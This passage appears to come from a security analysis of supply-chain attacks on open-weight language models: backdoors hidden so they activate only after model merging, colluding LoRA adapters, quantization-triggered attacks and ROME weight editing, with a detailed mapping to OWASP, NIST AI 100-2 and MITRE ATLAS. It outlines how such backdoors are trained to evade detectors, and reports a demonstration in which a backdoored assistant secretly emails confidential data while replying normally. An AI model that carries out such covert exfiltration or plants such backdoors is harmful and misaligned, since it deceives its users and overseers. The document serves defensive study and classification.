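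The merge settings also affect how harmful the merged model is. Where Li and colleagues had no fixed value for a setting, they searched for the one that gave the most harmful result, so the last row is close to a worst case. When they scaled the combined change down to 0.4, the merged Llama 3 model answered only 20.0% of harmful requests. Giving one Mistral model 90% of the weight in the average lowered the rate for that merge to 46.9%. A safety-aware merge method gave nearly all the weight to one model. Li and colleagues count that as a failure of the defence because the user doesn't get a proper merge, but it also keeps the two harmful pieces apart.

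*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes SMOKE, an attack that removes the need for a second malicious model. SMOKE requires both a merge and a trigger phrase. The paper describes a region in the space of possible weights where models refuse harmful requests even when the trigger is present. The attacker places a model just inside the edge of this region, and merging shifts its weights enough to move it outside.

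Not every shift would do that, and the attacker can't know in advance which one the victim will cause. SMOKE therefore simulates merges during training. Each round starts with a random low-rank change to the weights, the kind that fine-tuning tends to produce. SMOKE adjusts that change to make the backdoor as hard as possible to activate, then trains the model so that the trigger works despite the change. Without the adjustment, the trigger worked in at most 12.5% of cases after merging.

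Chen and colleagues tested the full method on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B. Before merging, the malicious models answered none of the 120 harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. After merging with one or two models from other developers, by any of three methods, they answered 85.83% to 95.83% of the requests with the trigger and 0% to 17.5% of those without it. A version of Merge Hijacking adapted to the same goal never exceeded 47% after merging.

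Checking the contributed model before the merge would not have helped. BEAT, a detector meant to pick out inputs that contain a trigger, scored between 50% and 58% on the malicious models before merging, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. On the merged models it scored 94% to 100%. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers need to check the merged model as well as the models that went into it. But BEAT inspects individual inputs, and half of the inputs in this test contained the trigger. A developer who tests a merged model with ordinary safety questions before release may never enter the trigger phrase.

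### Safety loss from ordinary merging

Merging can dilute safety training for the same reason that it dilutes a backdoor. Suppose someone averages two models fine-tuned from the same raw base model, one trained to hold safe conversations and the other trained only on mathematics. The merge keeps half of the change that taught the first model to refuse harmful requests, which may not be enough to make the merged model refuse them. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", as evidence that ordinary merging can weaken safety in this way.

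Merging doesn't always make models less safe. In the TrojanMerge experiments, merging the two original Llama 2 models produced a model that answered fewer harmful requests than either parent, and the Mistral merge fell between its two parents. Only the Llama 3 merge was less safe than both parents, answering about six more harmful requests out of 520 than the less safe parent. Chen and colleagues likewise found that merging an unaltered Llama-3.1-8B with a coding model lowered its rate of harmful answers from 8.33% to 2.5%. Most of the models in these tests refused nearly all harmful requests before merging, so the results provide little evidence about merges that include a model with no safety training.

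A user who finds that a merged model is unsafe can repeat the merge, leaving out a different source model each time. If the problem disappears when one model is left out, that model deserves a closer look. The test can't prove bad intent, and in an attack like TrojanMerge, the problem would disappear if either of the two malicious models were left out.

### Merges that leak private data

A merge might also expose information that one of the models has memorised. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage attack that uses merging to extract chosen people's personal information from a safety-trained model. The merge formula suggests that one model could contribute the memorised details while another weakens the training that kept the first from revealing them. Such an attack can only recover details that at least one of the merged models memorised, so the risk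 is greatest for organisations that fine-tune a model on customer or staff records and let outsiders merge it.

### Why a small adapter is enough

The simplest adapter has rank 1. For each matrix it changes, it stores one row of numbers a and one column b. When the layer receives an input x, the adapter adds

ΔW x = b (a · x)

The product a · x measures how strongly the input matches a pattern, and b is what the adapter adds to the layer's output when the input matches. If a · x is close to zero for ordinary text and large for text that contains the trigger, the adapter changes the layer's output only when the trigger appears. Real adapters usually have several pairs of a and b in many layers, and can respond to something as broad as a topic.

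A malicious adapter also doesn't have to add many new capabilities. The base model may already be able to send an email or answer a dangerous question, so the adapter only has to change when the model does so.

In a September 2026 article, Red Hat, a company that sells software for running AI models, warns about the vLLM feature that loads adapters into a running model. The feature is off by default and is marked in a source code comment as being for local development only. But companies sometimes copy development settings into a live system. Anyone who can reach the server's programming interface can then load an adapter, use it and remove it without restarting the server or changing a file on disk. The server's log would show little more than ordinary successful requests.

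An attacker can instead merge the adapter into the base model and upload the merged model, so the next user has no adapter file to inspect. OWASP also lists the risk that an attacker breaks into a service that merges or converts models. That attacker could do the same to the models of the service's customers.

### One backdoor in many adapters

People download adapters to add skills to a model, so a malicious adapter that does its advertised job badly will not spread far. *JailbreakLoRA* criticises earlier attacks for neglecting this, and explains that training for an attack and several useful tasks at once is difficult because the goals interfere with each other. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues add that older methods often need training data that the attacker can't get.

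*LoRATK* describes a way around both problems. The attacker trains one adapter that contains only the backdoor, then merges it with useful adapters that other people have shared. The combined adapters keep both the skill and the backdoor. Merging takes no further training, so each new malicious adapter requires only some arithmetic. Dilution is much less of an obstacle than in Merge Hijacking, because the attacker does the merging and can adjust the coefficients and test each result before uploading it. Users have a good reason to download these adapters because the advertised skill is real.

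### Colluding adapters

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) applies the merge-activated attack to adapters. Each of two adapters leaves the base model safe when loaded alone, but a user who loads both gets a model that answers harmful requests, even without a trigger phrase.

The attacker trains the two adapters in a repeating cycle of three steps. In the first, only the first adapter is active, and the model learns a useful skill and to refuse harmful requests. The second step does the same with only the second adapter active and a different skill. In the third, both are active, and the model learns to comply with harmful requests while still handling ordinary ones normally. The adapters' changes to the weights add together, but the model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion. If refusals break down once the weights have moved 1 unit in some direction, two adapters that each move them 0.6 units that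 way will break refusals only when combined.

The experiments used Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-2B, with one adapter for Shakespearean style and one for mathematics. Each adapter had fewer than 0.5% as many weights as its base model. On Qwen2.5-7B, neither adapter alone produced any harmful answers to the test requests. With both loaded, an automated judge rated 100% of the answers harmful, and a second judge rated 91.1% harmful. On Llama3-8B, the harmful rate reached 98.2%. Rates were lower on HarmBench, a harder set of requests not used in training the attack, but they still rose sharply when both adapters were loaded.

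Pairing either malicious adapter with an unrelated coding adapter left the model mostly safe, so merging alone did not make it unsafe. Inspecting the weights also did little to identify the malicious adapters. SafeLoRA, a tool that compares an adapter's changes with a direction associated with safety training, gave them scores mostly between those of a harmless adapter and an openly harmful one, with no clear gap.

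*Colluding LoRA* argues that this makes checking a public collection of adapters impractical. A site with 10,000 adapters can test each one, but they form 49,995,000 pairs and far more groups of three. A company that uses adapters has a much easier job because it only needs to test the combination it plans to run. The attacker depends on users loading the right set. Splitting the attack among more adapters makes each one look safer but lowers the chance that anybody will load them all, so the paper recommends two or three as the best compromise for an attacker. The attacker could improve the odds by advertising the adapters as a matching set.

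### "The Mole in the Model"

Security researchers at originsec built a demonstration called "The Mole in the Model", which Red Hat reproduced in its September 2026 article. In the demonstration, an imaginary pharmaceutical company has an assistant that can send email. Red Hat used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with about half a billion weights, and trained a 35-megabyte adapter on 270 examples. Training took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card. All the drug data was invented, and the email tool only wrote to a local file.

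Red Hat then gave the model four requests, with and without the adapter. Without it, the model behaved properly every time. With it, the model still sent a routine email to a colleague and answered a question about public information. But the other two requests contained confidential drug data, and the model emailed that data to an outside address and gave the user an ordinary reply that didn't mention it. The trigger was the subject matter, so a text filter would have no odd phrase to catch. Four requests to one small model show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work or misfire in daily use.

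### Have these attacks happened outside research?

None of these studies documents a merge or adapter attack on a real victim. In each one, the researchers built their own malicious models and tested them under controlled conditions. *Colluding LoRA* states that its authors put no harmful adapters in public repositories.

An attacker could, however, start from the code and backdoored models that Wang and colleagues published so that others could check their results. Merging is also common. Chen and colleagues counted more than 160 merged models on Hugging Face that descend from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. A successful merge-activated attack would be hard to trace, because the malicious file passes its tests and the harm appears in a model that somebody else made. The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

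## Where does the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications put these attacks?

OWASP puts most of these attacks under supply chain, the third entry in its 2025 list (LLM03). The risks it gives as examples include malicious LoRA adapters and attacks through shared model merging, but not quantization. The next entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, overlaps with it, so some attacks belong in both.

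Each entry has a description, numbered examples, preventive measures, attack scenarios and references. LLM03 has nine examples of risk and thirteen scenarios. Many concern problems other than malicious weights, such as unclear software licences, outdated Python packages and data left in graphics card memory. Adapters and merging appear in the sixth and seventh risks and in three of the scenarios.

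### Adapters

The sixth risk is that a malicious LoRA adapter compromises the base model it is added to. OWASP says this can happen through a collaborative merge or through serving software such as vLLM or OpenLLM.

In one scenario, a compromised supplier provides a vulnerable adapter that somebody then merges into a language model on Hugging Face. In another, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter meant for a model that runs on the user's device. Once the adapter is part of the model, the attacker has a hidden way into the system. Both scenarios assume a compromised supplier, but the sixth risk is worded broadly enough to include an attacker who uploads a malicious adapter directly.

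OWASP says the altered adapter contains "hidden vulnerabilities and malicious code", which blurs the important difference between a backdoor in the weights and executable code. An adapter's weights are numbers, so a backdoor made of weights is not code in the usual sense. Some file formats can also contain real code that runs when somebody loads the file. A malware scanner may find that code, but it would not flag weights that make a model email confidential drug data to a stranger, as in Red Hat's demonstration. OWASP also describes a pre-trained model whose "malicious code" causes biased outputs "in certain contexts", which sounds much more like a backdoor than malware.

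OWASP names malicious LoRA adapters, but it doesn't mention adapters that are harmless alone and harmful when loaded together, or adapters that misbehave only when the base model is quantized. These newer variants still fit the phrase "malicious LoRA adapter", so they count as covered by general wording.

### Merging

The seventh risk concerns collaborative development. OWASP says an attacker can exploit a shared merge to introduce vulnerabilities into shared models, and can use merging "to bypass reviews".

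A backdoored model contributed to a shared merge directly fits the claim about introducing vulnerabilities, so that attack counts as named. OWASP does not explain the remark about reviews, which could mean that reviewers check each contributed model and miss harm that appears only after the merge. That would describe a merge-activated attack. The remark could also mean that users trust a merged model because of its place on a leaderboard and never review it. Since the text supports either reading, the merge-activated attack counts only as covered by general wording.

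OWASP cites a guide to combining adapters using PEFT, a Hugging Face software library, as its reference for merging, and vLLM's instructions for using adapters as its reference for adapters. Both pages show that the features exist, but neither reports attacks on them.

### The Safetensors conversion service

The seventh risk also covers services that convert models from one file format to another, and OWASP can cite an attack on such a service. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer published research on a conversion service at Hugging Face. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when somebody loads the file. The service converted pickle files to Safetensors, a newer format that stores the weights without any code, and a bot offered the converted file to the model's owner.

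The service had to load a pickle file before converting it, and HiddenLayer showed that a malicious file could therefore run code on the service. An attacker could then steal the bot's credentials and propose changes to other people's models under the bot's name. Owners had good reason to accept these proposals, because the bot's normal job was to make their files safer.

OWASP bases a scenario on HiddenLayer's research, in which the attacker uses a "model merge or format conversion service" to put malware into a publicly available model. OWASP calls this "an actual attack", but HiddenLayer demonstrated a weakness and did not report harm to a victim. The research covered only conversion, so it provides no evidence about merge services.

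OWASP's passages on model conversion do not cover quantization-activated attacks, although converting a model to GGUF often includes quantizing it. In OWASP's scenario, the attacker takes control of a conversion service and adds malware to somebody else's model. In a quantization-activated attack, the attacker prepares the weights beforehand, so the attack can work even if the service is uncompromised and works as intended. Securing the service would therefore stop HiddenLayer's attack but not a quantization-activated one.

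An attacker who controlled a quantization service could change the weights of any model that passed through it. That attack would fit OWASP's wording, since it would introduce a vulnerability through a model handling service. But it would be ordinary tampering, and the attacker would not need to exploit rounding.

### PoisonGPT

The clearest example of model tampering in LLM03 is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security. Mithril edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. OWASP calls this "direct tampering" because Mithril changed the model's parameters directly.

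The editing technique was ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. Suppose that one layer of a model uses a matrix W, and that the vector k is the layer's internal representation of "the first person on the Moon". The layer normally outputs Wk. The attacker works out another output, v, that would lead the model to answer "Gagarin", and then needs a new matrix W′ that turns k into v. The simplest choice is

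W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. For an input at right angles to k, the added term is zero, so the layer's output is unchanged. ROME refines this formula using statistics about ordinary inputs so that the edit disturbs the model's other knowledge less.

The added term has the same form as a rank-1 adapter, so Mithril could have distributed the same edit as a small LoRA file. OWASP's supply-chain entry would then cover it under the sixth risk, on adapters, instead of the fourth, on vulnerable pre-trained models, where it names ROME.

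### Quantization and pruning

Neither LLM03 nor LLM04 mentions quantization, pruning or any other kind of compression. In the full single-document edition (OWASP, 2024), the entries on prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling don't mention them either. Of these five entries, only LLM03 mentions LoRA, adapters or merging. The other five cover excessive agency, leaked system prompts, weaknesses in vector databases, misinformation and uncontrolled use of computing resources, which have more to do with how an application uses a model than with how the model's weights were made.

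A quantization-activated attack still fits the fourth supply-chain risk, where OWASP warns that a pre-trained model can contain hidden "malicious features" that the repository's safety evaluations have not identified. A full-precision model prepared to misbehave after rounding contains such a feature, and so does a model prepared to misbehave after pruning. OWASP's general wording therefore covers both attacks.

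LLM03 does not describe the attack, and the warning gives developers no reason to test the quantized copy separately from the original. OWASP comes closest to describing it in a scenario about a fine-tuned model that scores well on safety benchmarks but has "very targeted triggers". A reader who already knew about the attack could count quantization as a trigger, but nothing in the scenario suggests that OWASP had compression in mind.

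The eighth risk covers models that run on phones and other devices. OWASP discusses compromised manufacturing, weaknesses in operating systems and firmware, and attackers who repackage an app with a tampered model. It doesn't mention quantization here, although developers commonly quantize models for such devices. The accompanying scenario cites an attack on older predictive AI that affected 116 apps in Google's store, including some that recognise cash or use face recognition to unlock accounts.

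The idea of hiding an attack behind quantization was already three years old when OWASP published the list.

A malicious GGUF file that the attacker made needs no special treatment, because it is simply a harmful model in a compressed format. If the attacker also gives it a trusted model's name, it closely resembles OWASP's WizardLM scenario, in which an attacker exploits the removal of a popular model by publishing a fake version under the same name.

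### Where poisoning begins

OWASP describes LLM03 as focusing on "the supply-chain aspect" of risks that it also discusses in LLM04. LLM03 covers where a component came from and who could have interfered with it on the way, while LLM04 mostly covers what went into training.

In its LLM04 entry, OWASP defines data poisoning as manipulating pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. (Embedding data is text that software converts into lists of numbers, for example to make it searchable.) All five numbered examples in the entry concern harmful, sensitive or unverified material reaching the model. OWASP also warns that backdoors can be hard to find by testing.

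LLM04 has "model poisoning" in its title, but OWASP never defines the term. The description goes beyond training data, as OWASP warns there that models in shared repositories can contain malware hidden in pickle files. The entry's references also include PoisonGPT, which LLM03 cites as an example of direct tampering. PoisonGPT involved no poisoned training data, so it falls outside OWASP's definition of poisoning, which covers only models made malicious through their training data.

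A backdoored adapter can fall under either entry or both, depending on how it was made and distributed. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) backdoored adapters by poisoning a small fraction of their training examples, without harming their performance on the intended task. An adapter made this way and published for others to download fits both entries.

| How the adapter got its backdoor | Supply chain (LLM03) | Poisoning (LLM04) |
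|---|---|---|
| An attacker trains it on poisoned examples and publishes it | Yes | Yes |
| A company trains it on a public dataset that an attacker has poisoned | Yes | Yes |
| An employee adds poisoned examples to the company's own data | No | Yes |
| An attacker calculates its weights without training and publishes it | Yes | Not by the definition |

Going by OWASP's wording, a company that downloads a backdoored adapter should classify the incident under LLM03 first, because LLM03 lists malicious adapters as a risk and LLM04 does not mention adapters. It can add LLM04 if it learns that poisoned training data produced the backdoor. The company normally knows where it got the adapter, but it may never learn from the file whether poisoned data was the cause.

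Attacks activated by quantization often begin with training on harmful examples, so they can fit LLM04's definition as well as LLM03's warning about pre-trained models. TrojanMerge, which splits a calculated change between two models, fits LLM03 more easily than LLM04 because the harmful change does not come from poisoned training data.

Poisoned calibration data is harder to classify. Calibration text guides the compression of a finished model, so a strict reading of OWASP's definition of data poisoning, which lists pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding data, excludes it. LLM03 is broader and describes third-party data in general as something an attacker can poison or tamper with. That general wording covers calibration text from an outside source, but text that an employee has poisoned inside the company fits neither passage well.

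The 2025 OWASP list follows the same division in its links to MITRE ATLAS. It connects LLM03 to the ATLAS technique for compromising the supply chain, and LLM04 to the ATLAS technique for putting a backdoor in a model. A backdoored adapter downloaded from a stranger would match both techniques.

### Changes between editions

OWASP released version 1.0 of the list on 1 August 2023, version 1.1 on 16 October 2023 and the 2025 edition on 18 November 2024. HiddenLayer's research came out in 2024, so the passages based on it must have first appeared in the 2025 edition. The adapter and merging passages were probably new in that edition too, since OWASP introduces LoRA as one of the "new fine-tuning methods" that create new supply-chain risks. In their letter at the front of the edition, the project leaders highlight changes to four other entries but don't mention these additions.

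PoisonGPT was in the list before 2025. *LLM05*, a Japanese translation of the supply-chain entry from version 1.1, includes it among the references. Supply chain was fifth in that version and rose to third in 2025. The poisoning entry also became broader, having previously focused only on data poisoning, according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*.

The 2026 edition, current as of December 2026, again changes the boundary between supply chain and poisoning. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells application security software, reports that the supply-chain entry now includes "artifact-trust failure", while the poisoning entry "absorbs fine-tuning subversion". A malicious adapter probably still fits under supply chain, but one that an attacker made by fine-tuning may now fit better under poisoning. The 2025 edition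 treated an attacker fine-tuning and republishing a popular model as a supply-chain scenario.

Neither Invicti's summary nor OWASP's announcement of the new edition mentions quantization or merging. Both are short and could easily have left out individual examples, so the coverage levels given here apply only to the 2025 edition.

OWASP's current ranking method may not help these attacks gain attention. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The incidents count for a quarter of the ranking, and a community vote counts for the rest. Merge-activated and quantization-activated attacks have no known victims, so OWASP has little reason to include them based on the incident record. The experts who write and vote on the list would probably have to push for their inclusion.

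The new edition also replaces the links at the end of each entry with one appendix that maps all ten risks to fixed versions of nine other frameworks. Invicti's list of the nine includes MITRE ATLAS and two NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, which applies that framework to generative AI. The list does not include NIST AI 100-2, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, so anyone who wants to match an OWASP category to that taxonomy has to compare the two texts directly.

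## Where does NIST AI 100-2 put these attacks?

Most of these attacks fit the NIST AI 100-2 class of model poisoning (NISTAML.051), which the index lists under supply-chain attacks. The 2025 edition describes an attack through quantization in one sentence of its closing discussion but doesn't assign it a number. Its main text and glossary don't mention model merging or adapters, although some of the general wording covers both.

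### The numbered index

NIST AI 100-2 numbers its attack classes so that readers can find and cite them. The first two digits stand for a heading: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for supply chain. The third digit identifies the class. A class keeps its number when it appears under a second heading, so data poisoning is NISTAML.013 under both availability and integrity.

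NIST AI 100-2 has one list of attacks for predictive AI, which classifies or scores its input, and another for generative AI. Both have a supply-chain heading with model poisoning as its only entry. The predictive list has two more model poisoning entries that the generative list lacks: NISTAML.011, for attacks that make a model unusable, and NISTAML.026, for attacks that make it give wrong answers.

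In their 2024 experiments, Egashira and colleagues used the same technique to make quantized models write insecure code and, separately, to make them refuse harmless requests. By NIST's definitions, the insecure code is an integrity violation, because the output serves the attacker's purpose. The refusals are closer to an availability breakdown, because users lose access to something the model could do. NIST's list for generative AI has no model-poisoning number specific to either goal, so both attacks have to be classified under NISTAML.051.

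The index also differs from the main text and from NIST's diagram of attacks on generative AI. The diagram has a circle for each of the attacker's four goals but none for supply chain, which is a route to the victim rather than a goal.

| Attack | Generative index | Generative diagram | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | Supply chain, .051 | Included | Subsection of the supply-chain section |
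| Data poisoning | Availability and integrity, .013 | Included | Subsection of the supply-chain section |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | Missing | Included under misuse | Defined, without a number |
| Attack through quantization | Missing | Missing | One sentence, without a number |

The index at the front of NIST AI 100-2 omits even some numbered attacks. The main text assigns NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017 to attacks that use planted instructions to disrupt or slow down an AI system, but the index lists neither.

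### Poisoning as a kind of supply-chain attack

The chapter on predictive AI treats supply-chain attacks as a kind of poisoning, with a short passage on poisoned models from suppliers inside a long section on poisoning. The chapter on generative AI instead puts poisoning under supply-chain attacks. Its supply-chain section, 3.2, has one subsection on data poisoning and another on model poisoning.

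The reversal makes sense for large language models, whose developers gather training text from a huge number of outside sources. A published dataset may be only a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their pages before a developer downloads them. Developers also collect example answers and ratings from many people, any of whom could submit malicious ones.

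The supply chain category fits less well when an employee poisons the company's own fine-tuning data, since no supplier is involved. An analyst can still use NISTAML.013, which the index lists under availability and integrity but not supply chain.

A backdoored adapter can fall under several NIST identifiers. If an attacker trains and publishes it, NISTAML.051 covers how it reaches the victim, and NISTAML.023, backdoor poisoning, covers what it does. If an honest developer trained it on a public dataset that an attacker had poisoned, NISTAML.013 also applies.

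### Tampering and model control

NIST has no separate class for model tampering. In section 2.3.4, on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues describe model poisoning as an attempt to "directly modify the trained ML model" to make it do something malicious. PoisonGPT, a demonstration that OWASP calls direct tampering, fits that description.

The glossary is harder to reconcile with this. It defines poisoning as interference during the training stage, and model poisoning as poisoning that works through "model control". Somebody who edits a finished model has model control but hasn't interfered with its training. Section 2.3.4 deals specifically with trained models, so it is the better guide to what NIST means.

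Model control is the ability to change a model's parameters. Examples in the generative chapter are public fine-tuning services and openly available weights. Anyone who downloads an open model therefore has model control over their own copy, but an attacker still has to persuade a victim to use it.

NIST's definition fits quantization-activated attacks well, because the attacker prepares all the weights that the victim will round. In a merge, the attacker controls only one of the models, and in an adapter attack, only the added weights. The definition doesn't distinguish between controlling a whole model and controlling part of one.

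An attacker could also alter the software that quantizes or merges models. This fits "source code control" in the chapter on predictive AI, a capability that includes changing third-party libraries, but the chapter on generative AI doesn't list it. Breaking into a conversion service, as HiddenLayer demonstrated, would largely fall outside AI 100-2 because NIST leaves attacks on platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

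### NIST's narrower meaning of "backdoor"

In NIST's glossary, a backdoor responds to a pattern in the input, such as a white square in a picture. Most quantization-activated attacks have no such pattern and are instead activated when the victim quantizes the model. NIST's backdoor category, NISTAML.023, therefore doesn't fit them, even though researchers often call them backdoors. The glossary's definition of a "trojan" doesn't quite fit either, because it requires a signal from the attacker.

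The same problem arises with TrojanMerge and *Colluding LoRA*, whose harmful behaviour appears after a merge or when two adapters run together. But some attacks, such as Liu and Yan's attack on quantized agents and Chen and colleagues' merge attack SMOKE, need both a change to the model and a phrase in the input. Those fit NISTAML.023 as well as NISTAML.051.

NISTAML.051 is broad enough to include attacks without a trigger phrase. In section 3.2.2, Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can offer "maliciously designed models", and they mention backdoors only as an example. That description also fits a full-precision model built to misbehave after rounding.

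That section also covers what happens when the next developer changes a malicious model. It cites research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning and additional safety training. The backdoor in Merge Hijacking similarly survives being averaged with clean models. But the section doesn't mention that later changes could also activate an attack.

### Section 4.2.4, "Quantized Models"

Section 4.2.4 covers two risks in two short paragraphs. One is that lower precision amplifies errors inside the model, which makes the model easier to fool with specially altered inputs. This can happen to any quantized model, even one that nobody has tampered with.

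The other risk is the quantization-activated attack. Vassilev and colleagues write that common quantization methods can produce a harmful model "even though the full-precision counterpart appears benign", and that users might then deploy the quantized model. They cite *Exploiting LLM Quantization* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024, reference 118).

This one sentence is enough to count the attack as described, and a careful reader could conclude from it that testing the full-precision model is not sufficient. However, Vassilev and colleagues don't explain how the attacker uses rounding, which quantization methods are vulnerable, or who quantizes the model. In the experiments, the victim downloads a full-precision model and quantizes it, so a company that makes its own quantized copies is exposed too. Their warning about users "deploying the malicious quantized model" could instead suggest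 that the danger lies in downloading a quantized file from a stranger.

The section on quantized models is easy to miss because it is in the closing chapter on challenges, where no section has an attack number. It also doesn't mention poisoning or supply chains. Sections 3.2 and 4.2.2 discuss supply-chain problems but don't mention quantization. A security team that looked up NISTAML.051 and read the matching subsections would not learn about the attack.

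NIST could have classified the attack with its existing criteria. The target is a generative model, the attacker needs model control, and the attacker's goal depends on what the quantized model does. NIST also classifies attackers by their knowledge of the system, from "white-box" (full) to "black-box" (little or none). The attacker knows everything about the published model but may have to guess which quantizer the victim will choose, so the attack is "gray-box", between the two.

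The stage of the attack is less clear. NIST divides a model's life mainly into training and deployment, but the victim usually quantizes the model between the two. Quantization could fit under the step "the company optimizes and deploys the model" in NIST's diagram of how companies adopt language models, but NIST doesn't link any attack to the optimizing part.

### Adapters that remove refusals

The glossary defines "fine-tuning circumvention" as fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals or other built-in safety measures. The diagram places it under misuse, where the attacker wants to use a model in a way its owner tried to prevent. Vassilev and colleagues cite works on the technique, including one about cheaply removing the safety training from a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters.

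Training a LoRA adapter is a form of fine-tuning, so an adapter trained to strip refusals fits this definition. NIST doesn't mention adapters, so the definition covers them only through its general wording. The attack also has no number of its own, because the misuse heading, NISTAML.04, lists only prompt injection. An analyst would have to cite the heading itself.

NISTAML.051, supply-chain model poisoning, also applies if someone publishes the adapter and falsely advertises it as, say, a mathematics adapter, because this deceives the people who install it. It does not apply if they train the adapter for private use, because they attack the model's restrictions but do not attack anyone through a supply chain. It also does not apply if they publish the adapter with an honest description, because people who download it get what they wanted.

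NIST's definition of fine-tuning circumvention, read literally, excludes attacks that involve no fine-tuning. TrojanMerge is one example, because the attacker weakens the merged model's refusals by calculation. The attack still fits NIST's broader definition of misuse, which covers any deliberate attempt to get around a model's restrictions.

*Colluding LoRA* is a better match because the attacker fine-tunes the pair of adapters to remove refusals, even if testing either adapter alone would not reveal this.

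NIST AI 100-2 does not cover accidental loss of refusals, because it excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary. This exclusion applies to any model that becomes less safe because of ordinary quantization, pruning or merging, however harmful its answers are.

### Merging, adapters and pruning in the full text

The main text and glossary of the 2025 edition do not mention model merging, adapters or LoRA. Section 4.2.4 cites a paper on QLoRA, a method for training LoRA adapters on a quantized model, but only as evidence that people increasingly quantize generative models.

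NIST AI 100-2 covers malicious adapters in general wording. Section 3.2 lists the "integration or adaptation of third-party-developed AI models" among the new dependencies in AI development. Section 2.3.4 refers to poisoned "components of the model" from suppliers, which describes an adapter file fairly well. But the poison in that passage is "malicious code", as in OWASP's list. The example is an attack that manipulates the random numbers used in training, which has little in common with a small file of harmful weights.

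Section 2.3.4 comes surprisingly close to describing a merge attack. Most of it concerns federated learning, in which many participants train copies of one model on their own data and a server combines the results. In the simplest version, the server averages the changes from n participants:

new model = old model + (1/n) × [(model₁ − old model) + … + (modelₙ − old model)]

This is the basic merge formula with every coefficient set to 1/n. Averaging dilutes a malicious participant's change just as merging dilutes a malicious contributor's, and both can compensate by scaling the change up. With ten participants, multiplying the harmful change by ten cancels out the averaging. Section 2.3.4 calls this "model boosting", and Merge Hijacking uses a similar amplification.

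Federated learning and model merging differ in ways that affect the attacker. Federated learning normally runs for many rounds, and NIST AI 100-2 notes that most backdoors fade unless the malicious participants keep contributing. A merge often happens only once, so there are no later rounds in which the backdoor could fade. The people who merge models may also have no contact with the people who made them. A passage about federated learning therefore doesn't describe attacks through model merging. The phrase "maliciously designed models" covers these attacks only in general terms, whether the backdoor survives the merge or the merge activates it.

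The classification of a merge attack can also depend on the attacker's goal. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* uses a merge to recover personal information that a model has memorised. NIST's privacy class for this result is data extraction (NISTAML.038). NIST also mentions related research in which fine-tuning helped extract personal information from a model's original training data. An analyst could use NISTAML.038 for the theft and NISTAML.051 for the malicious model that enabled it.

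The main text mentions pruning only as a defence. Section 2.3.3 lists it with retraining and fine-tuning as a way to repair a model after someone detects a backdoor. In the attack from *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, pruning makes the model harmful. NIST's general wording about malicious models covers this attack, but the text has no specific warning about it, so a reader could reasonably conclude that pruning makes a suspicious model safer.

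Poisoned calibration data is a borderline case. NIST's definition of data poisoning requires control over training data, and calibration text is not training data in the usual sense. The supply-chain section lists data collection as a dependency, which is broad enough to cover calibration text from an outside source but not text that an employee has altered inside the company.

NIST AI 100-2 was published in March 2025, too early to include TrojanMerge and SMOKE, which date from 2026. *BadMerging* came out in 2024, but Vassilev and colleagues did not intend to cover every published attack. They counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024 in one online archive alone.

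### Editions and corrections

NIST published the previous edition on 4 January 2024 and the current one on 24 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats (NIST.AI.100-2 E2025)*. The previous edition, by Vassilev and three colleagues, has 2023 in its publication number. The current edition adds two authors.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* appeared in May 2024, between the two editions, so the sentence reporting its results must be new in the 2025 edition. Section 4.2.4 doesn't cite *Qu-ANTI-zation*, the 2021 paper on image classifiers, and the 2025 chapter on predictive AI doesn't discuss quantization.

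According to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues, NIST has corrected the 2025 edition once, uploading a new PDF on 1 April 2025 with updated author affiliations and better text descriptions of the figures. Neither change affects how NIST classifies attacks.

In June 2025, NIST reported an error on page x that could affect the index, but the notice doesn't describe the error. Page x contains the whole predictive list and the beginning of the generative one, including the generative availability attacks. NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017 would belong on that page, so their absence may be the error. The generative supply-chain heading is on the following page.

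NIST plans to update AI 100-2 as new attacks emerge. The OECD's catalogue entry for the publication still listed the March 2025 edition when an OECD analyst updated the entry on 17 May 2026.

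## Where does MITRE ATLAS put these attacks?

MITRE ATLAS classifies what an attacker does at each step, so a single attack falls under several entries. Altering a model's weights is one technique, publishing the model is another, and reaching a victim through the supply chain is a third. In release 2026.07, no technique mentions quantization, pruning or model merging, and only one mentions adapters. The techniques are worded broadly enough to cover most of these attacks, and the wording fits some of them better after MITRE revised several entries on 31 July 2026.

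### One attack as a series of techniques

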